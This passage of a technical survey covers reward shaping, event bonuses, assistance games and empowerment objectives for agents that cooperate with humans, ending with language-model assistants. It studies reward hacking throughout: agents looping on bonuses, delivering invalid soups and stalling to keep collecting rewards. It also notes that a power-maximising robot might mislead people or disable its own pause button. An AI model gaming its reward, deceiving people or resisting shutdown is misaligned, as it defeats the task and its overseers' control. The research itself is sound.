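| 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |

The ARMS agents collected the most reward but rarely reached their goals. With rewards every 20 steps, the team of 16 reached an average of about half a goal per 256-step episode. The agents had learned to move back and forth over the same waypoints, collecting a reward about half the time. When the researchers made the agents explore more, the team reached about eight goals per episode. Those agents had 1.96 collisions per step on 50 new maps, compared with 2.88 for agents trained without shaping.

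The waypoint rewards were themselves exploitable, so the totals in the table are a poor measure of success. Abboud and Gal report how many goals agents reached only for ARMS, so their results don't show whether it reached more than the distance potential did. The original reward was also delayed rather than terminal, and agents got some of it without finishing anything.

*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) uses language models to adjust the shaping but limits what they can change. The potential is a weighted sum of six measures for Level-Based Foraging, such as how close the players are to food and whether enough of them are in place to lift it. One model diagnoses problems in training, and another proposes new weights. The program trains briefly with each proposal and with the current weights, and adopts a proposal only if it does better than the current weights on the original reward.

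On the hardest task, three players had to collect four items on a 15 × 15 grid. These are the average and highest returns during training with MAPPO, where 1 means collecting everything:

| Shaping | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Fixed weights | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Weights chosen once by one model | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| LLM-ALSO | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The four methods differed little on the easier tasks with MAPPO. With QMIX, all four almost completely failed on the hardest task, where the best average was 0.04. So good shaping didn't make up for an unsuitable learning method.

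LLM-ALSO also used more training steps. On the hardest task, it tested 14 short branches of 500,000 steps each, and most of these 7 million steps were on top of the main run's 10 million. Some of its advantage may have come from trying several options and keeping the best.

Wu and colleagues' potential can use a record of earlier events, such as failed attempts to collect food, so they don't claim that their shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. As a safeguard, they test each change on the original reward. This would be hard with a human partner, who would have to practise with every branch. The person would also carry what they learned in one branch into the next, so a proposal could look better just because the program tested it later.

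## Bonuses for intermediate steps

Many designers give the agent a fixed reward for an intermediate event, such as picking up an ingredient or pressing a switch. An event bonus is easier to write than a potential because the designer only has to choose an event and a number. But the agent keeps the bonus even if it then undoes its progress, so it can repeat the event to earn the bonus again.

### How a bonus can be worth more than the goal

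Suppose the agent in the switch-and-door example gets 1 when both walkers have arrived, plus a bonus b each time it steps on the switch. After its first press, on step 2, it can walk to its goal in four more steps. Or it can keep stepping off the switch and back on, which brings another b every second step. Counting from the step after the first press, the two plans are worth

finishing: γ³

pressing for ever: γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb ÷ (1 − γ²)

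With γ = 0.9, these come to 0.729 and 4.74b, so if b is above 0.154, the agent does better by pressing for ever while the human waits at their goal. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 is enough, because later bonuses lose less of their value.

A time limit ends the loop, but the agent still has an incentive to stall. With a limit of 100 steps and no discounting, the agent does best by pressing the switch until step 96 and reaching its goal on step 100. If b is above 0.5, it never goes to its goal, because two more presses are worth more than reaching it.

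The best-known case is a simulated cyclist that rode in circles instead of heading for its goal. Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained it, reported in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) that it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of this kind to rewards that aren't derived from a potential function.

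### The bonuses built into Overcooked

Training code for Overcooked usually adds three bonuses to the 20 points for a delivery: 3 points for each ingredient that goes into a pot, 3 for fetching a useful dish and 5 for collecting a finished soup. A three-onion soup therefore earns 17 points in bonuses before anyone delivers it.

Researchers disagree about who should get these points. In *GARDEN* (2026), a study of automatically generated rewards, the built-in bonuses go only to the cook who acts. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn one kitchen after another, adds the same amounts to a reward that both cooks share. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that interpret images, uses smaller bonuses and counts them in the final score. Half of its 20 points for each soup come from intermediate steps, so a pair can score without delivering anything.

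*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) reports that who receives a bonus can determine whether two cooks learn to cooperate at all. The main test was the Forced Coordination kitchen, which a counter divides in two. One cook, the supplier, has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots. In this version of the game, a pot can start cooking with fewer than three onions, but only a three-onion soup earns the delivery reward. Each cook learned from half the delivery reward plus its own bonuses.

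With the delivery reward alone, the pairs scored 0 in both the divided kitchen and Asymmetric Advantages. When the built-in bonuses went to whichever cook acted, they averaged 0.4 points in the divided kitchen. In a separate set of 150 test episodes, pairs trained with these bonuses did deliver 407 soups, but all were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

The bonuses make this behaviour easy to understand. The cook at the pots gets 3 for placing one onion and 5 for picking up the soup, so it earns 8 from a one-onion soup. It earns 24 from a three-onion soup: 9 for the onions, 5 for the pickup and 10 for its half of the delivery reward. Both soups earn it 8 per onion, but the one-onion soup does so sooner. The supplier gets 3 for a useful dish, but it gets nothing for an onion unless the pair delivers a valid soup.

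Urgun and Gungor then split the same bonuses equally between the cooks. The average score rose from 0.4 to 65.6, or slightly more than three soups per episode, although each event still earned the pair the same total bonus. Sharing gave the supplier a reason to pass onions, but it didn't remove the bonus for picking up invalid soups, and the pairs still delivered 1.2 of those per episode.

### Measuring what a reward encourages

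Urgun and Gungor also developed a program to look for such faults before training. It replays a recorded moment from the game twice. In one replay, a cook interacts with whatever it is facing while its partner stays still, and in the other both stay still. The difference between the cook's two rewards shows what the reward encourages at that moment. The difference was +5 for picking up an invalid soup and 0 for starting to cook an incomplete recipe, so the reward did nothing to discourage cooking too early.

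A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, received these measurements and rewrote the reward as a short program. It could try each revision in brief training runs. The researchers selected the final program only by how well the trained cooks did on the original task. These are the main steps in the divided kitchen, each from a single training run:

| Reward | Score | Invalid soups per episode |
|---|---|---|
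| Built-in bonuses | 2.0 | 2.60 |
| Penalties for invalid soups | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Shared credit for placing onions added | 110.7 | 0.13 |
| Pickup bonus corrected as well | 111.3 | 0.07 |
| Credit to the supplier when the cook collects a valid soup | 128.7 | 0.27 |

Removing the loophole alone left the cooks doing nothing useful. The large gain came when the model added shared credit, along with a small penalty for holding a dish too early.

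When the cook places an onion, the final program gives a credit of 4.5 to the cook and 1.5 to the supplier. To isolate the effect of sharing, the researchers gave all 6 to the cook and changed nothing else. The score fell by 67.7 points, to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

The third task was Level-Based Foraging on a 10 × 10 grid, where two players had to lift three items together within 50 steps. Here the hand-made shaping was a discounted change in distance to the nearest food, not an event bonus. These are the average results from five new training runs per reward:

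| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | 0 | 0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-made shaping, shared in the kitchens | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Language model, training records only | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Language model with tools and measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

In foraging, the hand-made shaping nearly doubled the average return over the course of training but did not improve the final result. The difference between the final results, 0.664 and 0.704, is well within the variation between runs. Based on the measurements, the shaping may not have helped more because it rewarded a player for approaching its own nearest food even when this took the pair further from an item they could lift together. The repaired reward slightly penalised such moves.

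The evidence for the repaired reward is weaker than its first place in every column suggests. Its lead over the shared bonuses in the divided kitchen could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −8.8 to 50.3 points. With twice as much training, the language model that saw only training records nearly caught up, at 163.1 against 168.0. The researchers ran each search only once and had to design the measurements separately for each task. Moving the credit had a much larger effect, which appeared in every run.

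That effect applies only to learners that keep a separate reward for each agent. If a learner adds all the rewards into one team total, it makes no difference which cook receives a bonus. These experiments also used trained agents for both cooks, whereas a person who knows the game will pass onions without a bonus.

The problem can still arise with a person when the agent supplies the onions. If the agent gets bonuses only for onions it puts in the pot itself, it earns nothing when the person puts in an onion it supplied. The designer must then decide which of the person's actions should earn the agent a bonus. Counting all of them would reward the agent for work the person would have done anyway, which could encourage the agent to free-ride.

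### Fading the bonuses out

A common precaution is to reduce the bonuses during training:

reward = task reward + η × bonuses

Here η starts high and falls to 0. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses this formula in a cooking game with bonuses for steps such as washing dishes and dealing with hazards. The bonuses help the agents explore early on, while the final policy depends mainly on deliveries.

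In the switch example with γ = 0.9, suppose the bonus starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to 0. It drops below the threshold of 0.154 after 69% of training. From then on, finishing is the best policy, and the agent has the remaining 31% of training to unlearn the loop. If it has never reached the goal by then, it has no reason to prefer finishing and may stop pressing the switch. Fading the bonus too early brings back the original problem of a reward the agent never finds.

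Fading out the bonuses doesn't correct the division of credit either. If the supplier hasn't learned to pass onions while the bonuses are high, there will be few valid soups to learn from once the bonuses are gone.

Wang and colleagues, who developed CooT, tested how much two older methods depend on such bonuses. One was Hidden-Utility Self-Play. The other, Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP), encourages variety among the training partners. The researchers trained versions of both with only the game's own sparse reward, then tested them with unfamiliar simulated partners:

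| Kitchen | Hidden-Utility, sparse only | Hidden-Utility, with bonuses | MEP, sparse only | MEP, with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 10.2 | 41.1 | 4.6 | 40.3 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | −1.9 | 29.4 | 5.6 | 16.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.3 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 130.9 | 134.0 | 133.5 | 127.4 |
| Bothway Coordination | 41.8 | 55.0 | 13.1 | 22.8 |

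Bonuses made a large difference in Coordination Ring, where the cooks keep getting in each other's way, but almost none in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. MEP failed in Counter Circuit with or without bonuses.

Other sparse-only scores in Asymmetric Advantages are high, so Urgun and Gungor's score of 0 there probably reflects their short training, only 409,600 steps, and their choice of learner more than a limit on what an agent can learn from a delivery reward. The divided kitchen is harder. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), a standard learner without bonuses couldn't learn it within a million steps.

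### Bonuses for exploring and influencing

Some bonuses don't name any event in the task. Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024), in *BCR-DRL*, reward the agent for unusual actions and for responding to what the human does. They call the result a behaviour- and context-aware reward:

reward = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × |log π(a)| + w₃ × |log π(a) − log π(a′)|

The task reward includes Overcooked's usual bonuses, which gradually shrink to zero. π(a) is the probability the agent's policy gave to a, the action it took. To calculate the last term, the program simulates the situation in which only the human had moved, finds the action a′ that the agent would choose there, and compares the probability of a′ with that of a.

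The middle term gives a larger bonus for rarer actions. The bonus is 0.36 for an action with a probability of 0.7 and 2.30 for one with a probability of 0.1. Its average over the agent's possible actions equals the policy's entropy, a standard measure of randomness. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus on average by being less predictable, which helps it find rewards but could annoy anyone working with it.

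The weights depend on how each reward has changed since the previous round of training, and both extra terms disappear after a cut-off. The designer has to choose the cut-off for each kitchen by looking at the learning curve. The cut-off was round 100 in Cramped Room, where waiting until round 150 made the results worse, and round 300 in Coordination Ring.

Hao and colleagues trained agents with one model of human play and tested them with another, both based on Carroll and colleagues' recordings. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward raised the score from deliveries by about 20% in Cramped Room. In Asymmetric Advantages, learning levelled off after about 130 rounds instead of 210, a roughly 38% improvement in sample efficiency. The reward helped little in Coordination Ring, which the researchers attribute to its small size, since an agent there explores most situations without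 help.

These figures come from play with fixed programs, so they don't measure how people would react to the agent or change their own play. Hao and colleagues mention preliminary tests, without giving numbers, in which the agent worked better with real people than with the human models, and scores rose as people got used to the game. Some of that improvement may have come from the people, who could adapt, while the models sometimes froze.

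An influence bonus rewards an agent for changing its partner's actions or performance. Hao and colleagues tested an older bonus of this kind for comparison. In Asymmetric Advantages, the performance of the agent trained with it dropped sharply when the agent was tested with a different human model. The agent had presumably learned ways of affecting one partner that didn't work on another.

An agent can have a large influence on its partner by standing in the way, so it matters how an influence bonus is defined. In the method that Fayad and Ibrahim used for Push-Box and Secret Room, one agent tries to reduce the gap between its partners' estimated returns and the targets they are learning towards, which ties influence more closely to the partners' progress. Agents trained with an older bonus, which rewards influence on a partner's actions, averaged 87 in Push-Box and solved Secret Room 25%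 of the time, compared with 147 and 68% for Fayad and Ibrahim's method. Their method also includes exploration bonuses, which may explain some of the difference.

### How experts choose rewards

Designers usually choose bonuses by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the results of asking researchers how they had arrived at the rewards in their published driving studies. Researchers explained the process for eight papers, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked satisfactory.

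In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design rewards for an agent. All 30 had training or research experience in reinforcement learning. The agent moved around a small gridworld with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was to keep it from being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose one reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

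A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough for every available algorithm to learn from, but 97% of participants added shaping. Of all participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of the food and water. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

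The most common cause was rating each state by how good it seemed, which 83% of participants did. One of them gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though the ranking of states looks reasonable. The agent can collect 0.3 on every step by standing at the water and drinking, while a trip to the food risks thirst and a reward of −1. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

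Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues took 22 participants who had each tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier arrangements, and retested their rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a reward they had rejected did much better than their final choice on at least one algorithm. In a larger test of 5,196 rewards, the ranking with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking with γ = 0.8.

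The study used one small task with a single agent, and participants had only an hour. When the agent has a partner, the designer also has to consider who receives each reward and how the partner will respond, so there are more ways to make mistakes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's own preferences between patterns of behaviour. This could help designers check their rewards, though it is only as reliable as the preferences the person gives.

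### When bonuses are worth the risk

The case for bonuses is strongest when the agent would otherwise never succeed, since scoring 65.6 points with imperfect bonuses is much better than scoring 0 with the correct reward. The case is weak when the agent can already find the goal. In one of Booth and colleagues' comparisons, the plain task reward was the best of 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms. The results from foraging and Asymmetric Advantages also suggest that bonuses may add little when the agent can earn the task reward without them.

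A sensible first step is therefore to train without bonuses and count the early successes, which are more likely with a competent human partner. If there are too few, the designer can start the pair nearer the goal or use potential-based shaping before trying bonuses for specific events.

Designers who still need event bonuses can make them harder to exploit. Chirra and colleagues report that Overcooked V2 gives the pickup bonus only for a correct dish and deducts 20 points for a wrong delivery. Yu and colleagues distinguish ingredients that keep a valuable order possible from "catastrophic" ones that make the pot worthless. The Overcooked V2 rules would deny the bonus to the one-onion soups. The test for catastrophic ingredients would not flag them, because the first onion still allows a valid soup and the mistake is to start cooking too soon. Both approaches require the designer to know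 which intermediate steps are mistakes.

Giving each bonus only once per episode prevents loops but can still change what the agent should do. Suppose the agent's reward depends only on its own arrival, and the designer adds a bonus for its first press of the switch. With γ = 0.9, a bonus above 0.154 makes the two-step detour worthwhile, so the agent opens the door even if the human has left. A bonus that is still in place when training ends is in effect part of the objective, so the designer should choose it as carefully as the weight on the human's arrival.

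Bonuses for intermediate steps can be useful if the person chooses them. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people playing Overcooked could discourage, ignore or encourage each of three activities by their AI partner: placing onions, plating soup and delivering it. These settings gave the agent bonuses of −1, 0 and 1, on top of the 1 it earned for every delivery by either player. If the person discouraged deliveries, the agent got 0 for making one itself and 1 when the person made one, so it had a reason to leave deliveries to them.

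## Helping when only the human knows the goal

A designer who trains an agent on the switch and the door can type in the human's destination, but a robot in somebody's kitchen has to work out what the person wants. Assistance games model the robot's situation. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows which goal earns it. The designer supplies a list of possible goals and a probability for each, called the prior. At the start of every episode, the program draws a goal and shows it only to the human.

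When the reward comes only at the end of an episode, the agent can't use it to test a guess about the goal during that episode. Its only evidence until then is what the human does. Over many training episodes with different goals, it can learn which human actions go with which goals.

### Help now or wait

Suppose the human's goal is on the left or on the right, with equal probability, and the agent can clear one of the two paths. The human steps left. People step left 80% of the time when their goal is on the left and 30% of the time when it is on the right, perhaps to get round an obstacle. The agent's belief that the goal is on the left becomes

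(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The agent can clear the left path now or wait until it is sure. With γ = 0.9, and an arrival on step T worth γᵀ, the possible outcomes are:

| Agent's choice | Human arrives | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the correct path now | step 5 | 0.590 |
| Clears the wrong path now | step 9 | 0.387 |
| Waits to be sure | step 6 | 0.531 |

Helping now is worth 0.727 × 0.590 + 0.273 × 0.387 = 0.535, slightly more than waiting. Helping and waiting have equal value at a belief of 0.709.

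Helping now takes slightly longer on average than waiting, at 6.09 steps compared with 6. It scores higher because discounting the goal reward favours an uncertain arrival time over a certain one with the same average. With γ = 0.99, the break-even belief rises to 0.746 and the agent should wait. A designer who picks γ to speed up training therefore also decides how readily the agent acts on a guess.

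The decision depends just as much on the model of the human. If people with a goal on the right step left half the time, rather than 30% of the time, the correct belief is only 0.615 and helping is worth 0.512. An agent that still assumes 30% makes the wrong choice.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Most early assistance games had only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft. The human sees a plan of the house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the human's actions.

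Both players gain 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one, so the reward is not terminal. The program uses these rewards in training, but the assistant doesn't observe them while it works.

An assistant trained with PPO, the standard learning algorithm, could easily build a house when it knew the plan but was almost useless when it didn't. Most of its early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, along with other changes, raised its share of the house to 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this kind of reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

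Their own method separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The program then searches through possible future moves using these predictions. With the same human model, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human model's building actions from 200 to 158.

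The researchers also compared eight models of human players. Models trained only to earn reward built much faster than people do and produced the worst assistants. The best models imitated recorded players and planned ahead, which let them build at about a human pace.

In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times: once for practice, then alone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with the new assistant, and with an expert human. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

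Rewarding only a finished house would make this task harder, since PPO failed even with a reward for every block. But the part of the network that predicts the plan could still learn in the same way, because it is trained on the plans themselves, which are available during training.

### Moves that people mean as signals

A person who breaks a misplaced block is partly communicating with the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that an agent that ignores this communication can become impossible to correct. In its block-building example, the human and the robot have stacked two blocks and have two left to place, and the human goes first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

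Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if building alone. Someone who wants A must place a block at the side, whereas someone who wants B could start with either position. If the robot's prior for A is b, its belief in A after a side move is

b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot is certain that they want B and completes it at the side. So a human who wants A can't get it, whatever they do. The same is true for any prior below ⅓.

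The robot can solve this problem by assuming that people choose their moves with its reaction in mind. Someone who wants B does better to start on top, which leaves no doubt about the goal, than to make a side move, which might make the robot think of A. A side move is therefore evidence for A. If people always choose the better signal, the robot's belief in A rises to 1 after a single side move, whatever its prior was. The person can redirect the robot, which is what "corrigible" means here.

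This works in one step only if each goal has its own signalling move, the person loses no progress by signalling, and the person chooses consistently. Suppose people choose each move with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where a higher β means more consistent choices. Suppose also that the prior probability of A is 0.2 and that people imagine the robot reacting with β = 1. A side move then raises the robot's belief in A to 0.71 if the human's β is 5, but only to 0.31 if it is 1, in which case the robot would still build the wrong shape.

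The paper has no human participants, and people may not signal at all. If 20% of people want A, and those who don't signal start B at the side half the time, the pair builds the correct shape this often:

| How the robot reads a side move | Person doesn't signal | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| As if the person were building alone | 80% | 80% |
| As a deliberate signal | 60% | 100% |

A robot that reads the human's moves as signals does better on average if more than half of people signal. There is also a case for using it when fewer do, because the other robot fails everyone who wants A and gives them no way to correct it.

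### People who don't know what they want yet

In an assistance game, the human knows the goal from the start. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) drops this assumption. In one example, a person drinks either tea or coffee every morning without knowing which they will prefer. The drink they prefer gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and making the drink themselves reduces the reward by 0.1. The robot sees what the person makes but not how much they enjoy it.

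If the person knows their preference, the robot should watch for a day and then make the same drink every morning. If they don't, their first choice is random, and a robot that keeps copying it earns 0.5 a day on average. Without any help, the person would find out what they like and earn 0.9 a day. The best robot makes a drink on the first day so that the person can try it, lets them choose on the second day, and then copies that choice, which earns 1 a day from then on. A person's early actions may therefore be experiments, and an agent that treats them as evidence of a settled goal can leave the person worse off than having no agent.

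### Rewarding the agent for what the human can do

Another approach rewards the agent for increasing what the human could do, whether or not they do it, so the agent doesn't have to guess the goal. The usual measure is empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a person's next few actions could carry about the state that follows. If actions always have the same results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. A person shut in a room who can reach four squares has 2 bits of empowerment. If opening the door lets them reach 16, they have 4 bits, so the agent should open it even without knowing where they want to go.

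Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added this measure to an ordinary reward:

agent's reward = ordinary reward + c × human's empowerment

Their method requires no list of goals, but the agent has to know which states and actions are available to the human. They compared it with goal inference in a gridworld where blocks trap a simulated human and the agent can move the blocks. These are the results with the human trapped in the centre, where the average number of steps covers only successful trials:

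| Agent's method | Human reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference usually failed because the agent put a block on the real goal. The human then waited beside it and gave no further clues, so the agent never moved the block. When the human started in a corner, the gap was much smaller, and goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time.

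Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. An agent shared the controls and earned a reward for landing at the site, but it couldn't see where the site was. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this game, so the researchers substituted the spread of final positions after random actions. People landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary reward and 33% when this measure was added to it. When the researchers gave the measure too much weight, the agent kept the craft hovering and prevented people from landing.

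### A link between empowerment and the human's reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures how much the human's actual policy affects the future, rather than how much the best possible policy could. This quantity, called effective empowerment, is the information that the human's current action carries about a later state. The method estimates it with contrastive networks. One prediction of the future uses the human's action and another leaves it out. The agent's reward is the difference between their scores for the state that actually followed.

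The paper also proves what it calls the first formal link between empowerment and reward. If E is the total discounted effective empowerment and J is the human's average return, then

J ≥ (e ÷ β) × √E

where e is about 2.718 and β again measures how consistently the human chooses good actions. The proof assumes that the human's possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states, that the human can eventually reach every state, and that γ is close enough to 1.

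The lower bound applies to an average over all those possible rewards, so it guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal. Raising the bound also doesn't ensure a higher return. An agent could raise it from 0.2 to 0.4 while the return falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

In Overcooked with a simulated human, the method scored 91 in Cramped Room, compared with 69 for a partner acting at random and 39 for an agent that inferred the human's reward. The scores in Asymmetric Advantages, in the same order, were 72, 59 and 60. No method did well in Coordination Ring, where the best score was 8.4. In that layout, the agent learned to wait for the human to put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full.

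### Counting the goals a person can reach

Empowerment gives credit for any effect on the world, however pointless. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an example with four possible goals, three steps and a choice between two robot policies. Under the first policy, the human can reach any one goal on any step, or reach none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. Under the second, the human can't reach any goal but can flip one of seven useless switches, or none, on each step. That makes 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits, so a robot maximising empowerment chooses the second policy.

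*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* proposes a measure that avoids this by counting goals. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that the human would reach it if they tried. The human's power is then

log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person is certain to reach give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, so the robot gets more reward for making success reliable. In the example with the switches, the useful policy scores 2 bits and the switches score minus infinity.

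*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives this formula from a set of axioms. One requires that multiplying every probability by the same factor, as a common delay would, never changes which of two situations gives the person more power. Another requires that power rise when some capability shifts from a harder-to-reach goal to an easier one, which forces ζ above 1. A third requires that the measure not depend on what the goals are, so reaching a light switch counts as much as reaching a hospital.

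The robot in the 2025 proposal holds no belief about the person's actual goal, but the method still needs a list of possible goals. Each goal is a set of states to reach, and the list must be wide enough that everything that could happen fulfils at least one goal. The robot also needs a model of how well people choose. In a gridworld test where every open square counted as a possible goal, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way in all five training runs.

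Under the proposal, the robot would also limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long menu. The best number is about (e^β − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1), or six when β = 2 and ζ = 2. The robot would often ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. But it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals, or disable its own pause button if it judged its help valuable enough.

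The results depend heavily on the list of goals. In the example with the switches, the human can make 63 new patterns by flipping up to three switches. If the designer added each pattern to the list, the switches would score almost 6 bits and the useful policy would still score 2 bits. The paper with this example does not claim that empowerment or the power measure is a safe objective by itself.

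### Helping one person at another's expense

A wider range of options for one person can mean fewer for somebody else. Yang and colleagues tested this in 400 randomly generated 5 × 5 gridworlds, each with an assistant, a user and a bystander. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left them with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random. This happened in the following share of layouts:

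| What the assistant can do | Trained for empowerment | Trained for the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In others, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. When the assistant trained for the user's goal could freeze the bystander, it did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suggest that the other assistant had less reason to do this because its empowerment calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random.

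Comparing the assistant with a random one probably makes disempowerment look more common than comparing it with no assistant would. A random assistant sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the bystander alone can count as disempowering them. An assistant does actual harm when it stands on the bystander's goal or freezes them.

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose overall, but the user's fell. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the user's reward to give up to help the bystander.

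The 2025 power measure protects people with few options. If X is each person's effective number of options, the robot tries to keep the sum of 1/X small. Suppose the user and the bystander have two options each, so the sum is 1. If the bystander loses one, their term alone rises to 1, so the total stays above its starting value however many options the user gains. The protection is weaker when the user starts with only one option and the bystander with two. The sum then starts at 1.5 and falls to 1.25 if the user gains three options and the bystander loses one. An assistant could therefore still free a trapped user by leaving the bystander with only one option.

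### Wrong goals and unwanted options

An agent that infers goals does most harm when the real goal isn't on its list. Du and colleagues' results suggest roughly when that risk is worth taking. With γ = 0.9, and assuming every successful trial took the average time, goal inference is worth 0.76 when one of its two candidates is correct and 0.39 when neither is. Increasing empowerment is worth 0.60 in both cases. Goal inference is therefore better if the list has more than about a 57% chance of containing the real goal. The threshold would be higher if a wrong guess could cause lasting damage.

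An agent that keeps options open does worst when the person's goal reduces those options. Landing a spacecraft ends the flight, and the 2024 paper gives the example of a couple who have fewer holiday choices after having a child. If the agent receives the empowerment term on every step, it can keep collecting the term forever by preventing the person from finishing, much as it could with a repeated event bonus. With γ = 0.99, a term of more than 0.01 per step adds up to more than a reward of 1 for landing immediately.

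Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. In their gridworld, the agent could infer the goal while the human kept moving and switch to increasing empowerment when the human got stuck. It would then move the block it had put on the goal by mistake.

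## Language-model assistants rewarded at the end of a conversation

A person who asks a language model for help usually has information about the goal that the model lacks, much as in an assistance game. The assistant is the agent, the user is its partner, and each turn of the conversation is a step. A terminal reward is a single score that the assistant gets when it finishes the task or the conversation ends. For a program, the score might be 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. For an essay, another language model often assigns the score. These assistants learn from the reward, unlike the models in the maze study.

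The comparison with a fixed goal is loose, because users often work out what they want as they go. In training, the user is usually another language model instructed to play someone with a certain goal, and rarely a person.

### When a question is worth a turn

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. The assistant can write a draft at once, which is right half the time. Or it can ask which meaning the user intends and then write a draft that is certain to be right. A correct draft earns 1, with γ = 0.9 per turn. The value of each choice depends on what the user does after a wrong draft:

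| After a wrong draft, the user | Draft at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0.450 | 0.810 |
| Explains the mistake and gets a correct draft | 0.855 | 0.810 |

If the user always responds to a wrong draft by explaining what they wanted, drafting at once is slightly better than asking first, because the wrong draft prompts the same clarification as a question. Asking is better if more than 11% of users would give up after a wrong draft. The reward doesn't count the effort of reading a wrong draft, so an assistant trained with a very patient simulated user may learn to guess where real people would prefer a question.

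Even when asking is the better choice, training can easily fail to reward it. Many of these assistants learn with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that runs several conversations on the same task and compares each conversation's score with the group's average. In the basic version, every turn in a conversation gets the same credit. If the assistant asks a good question and then makes a mistake in the code, training makes both less likely.

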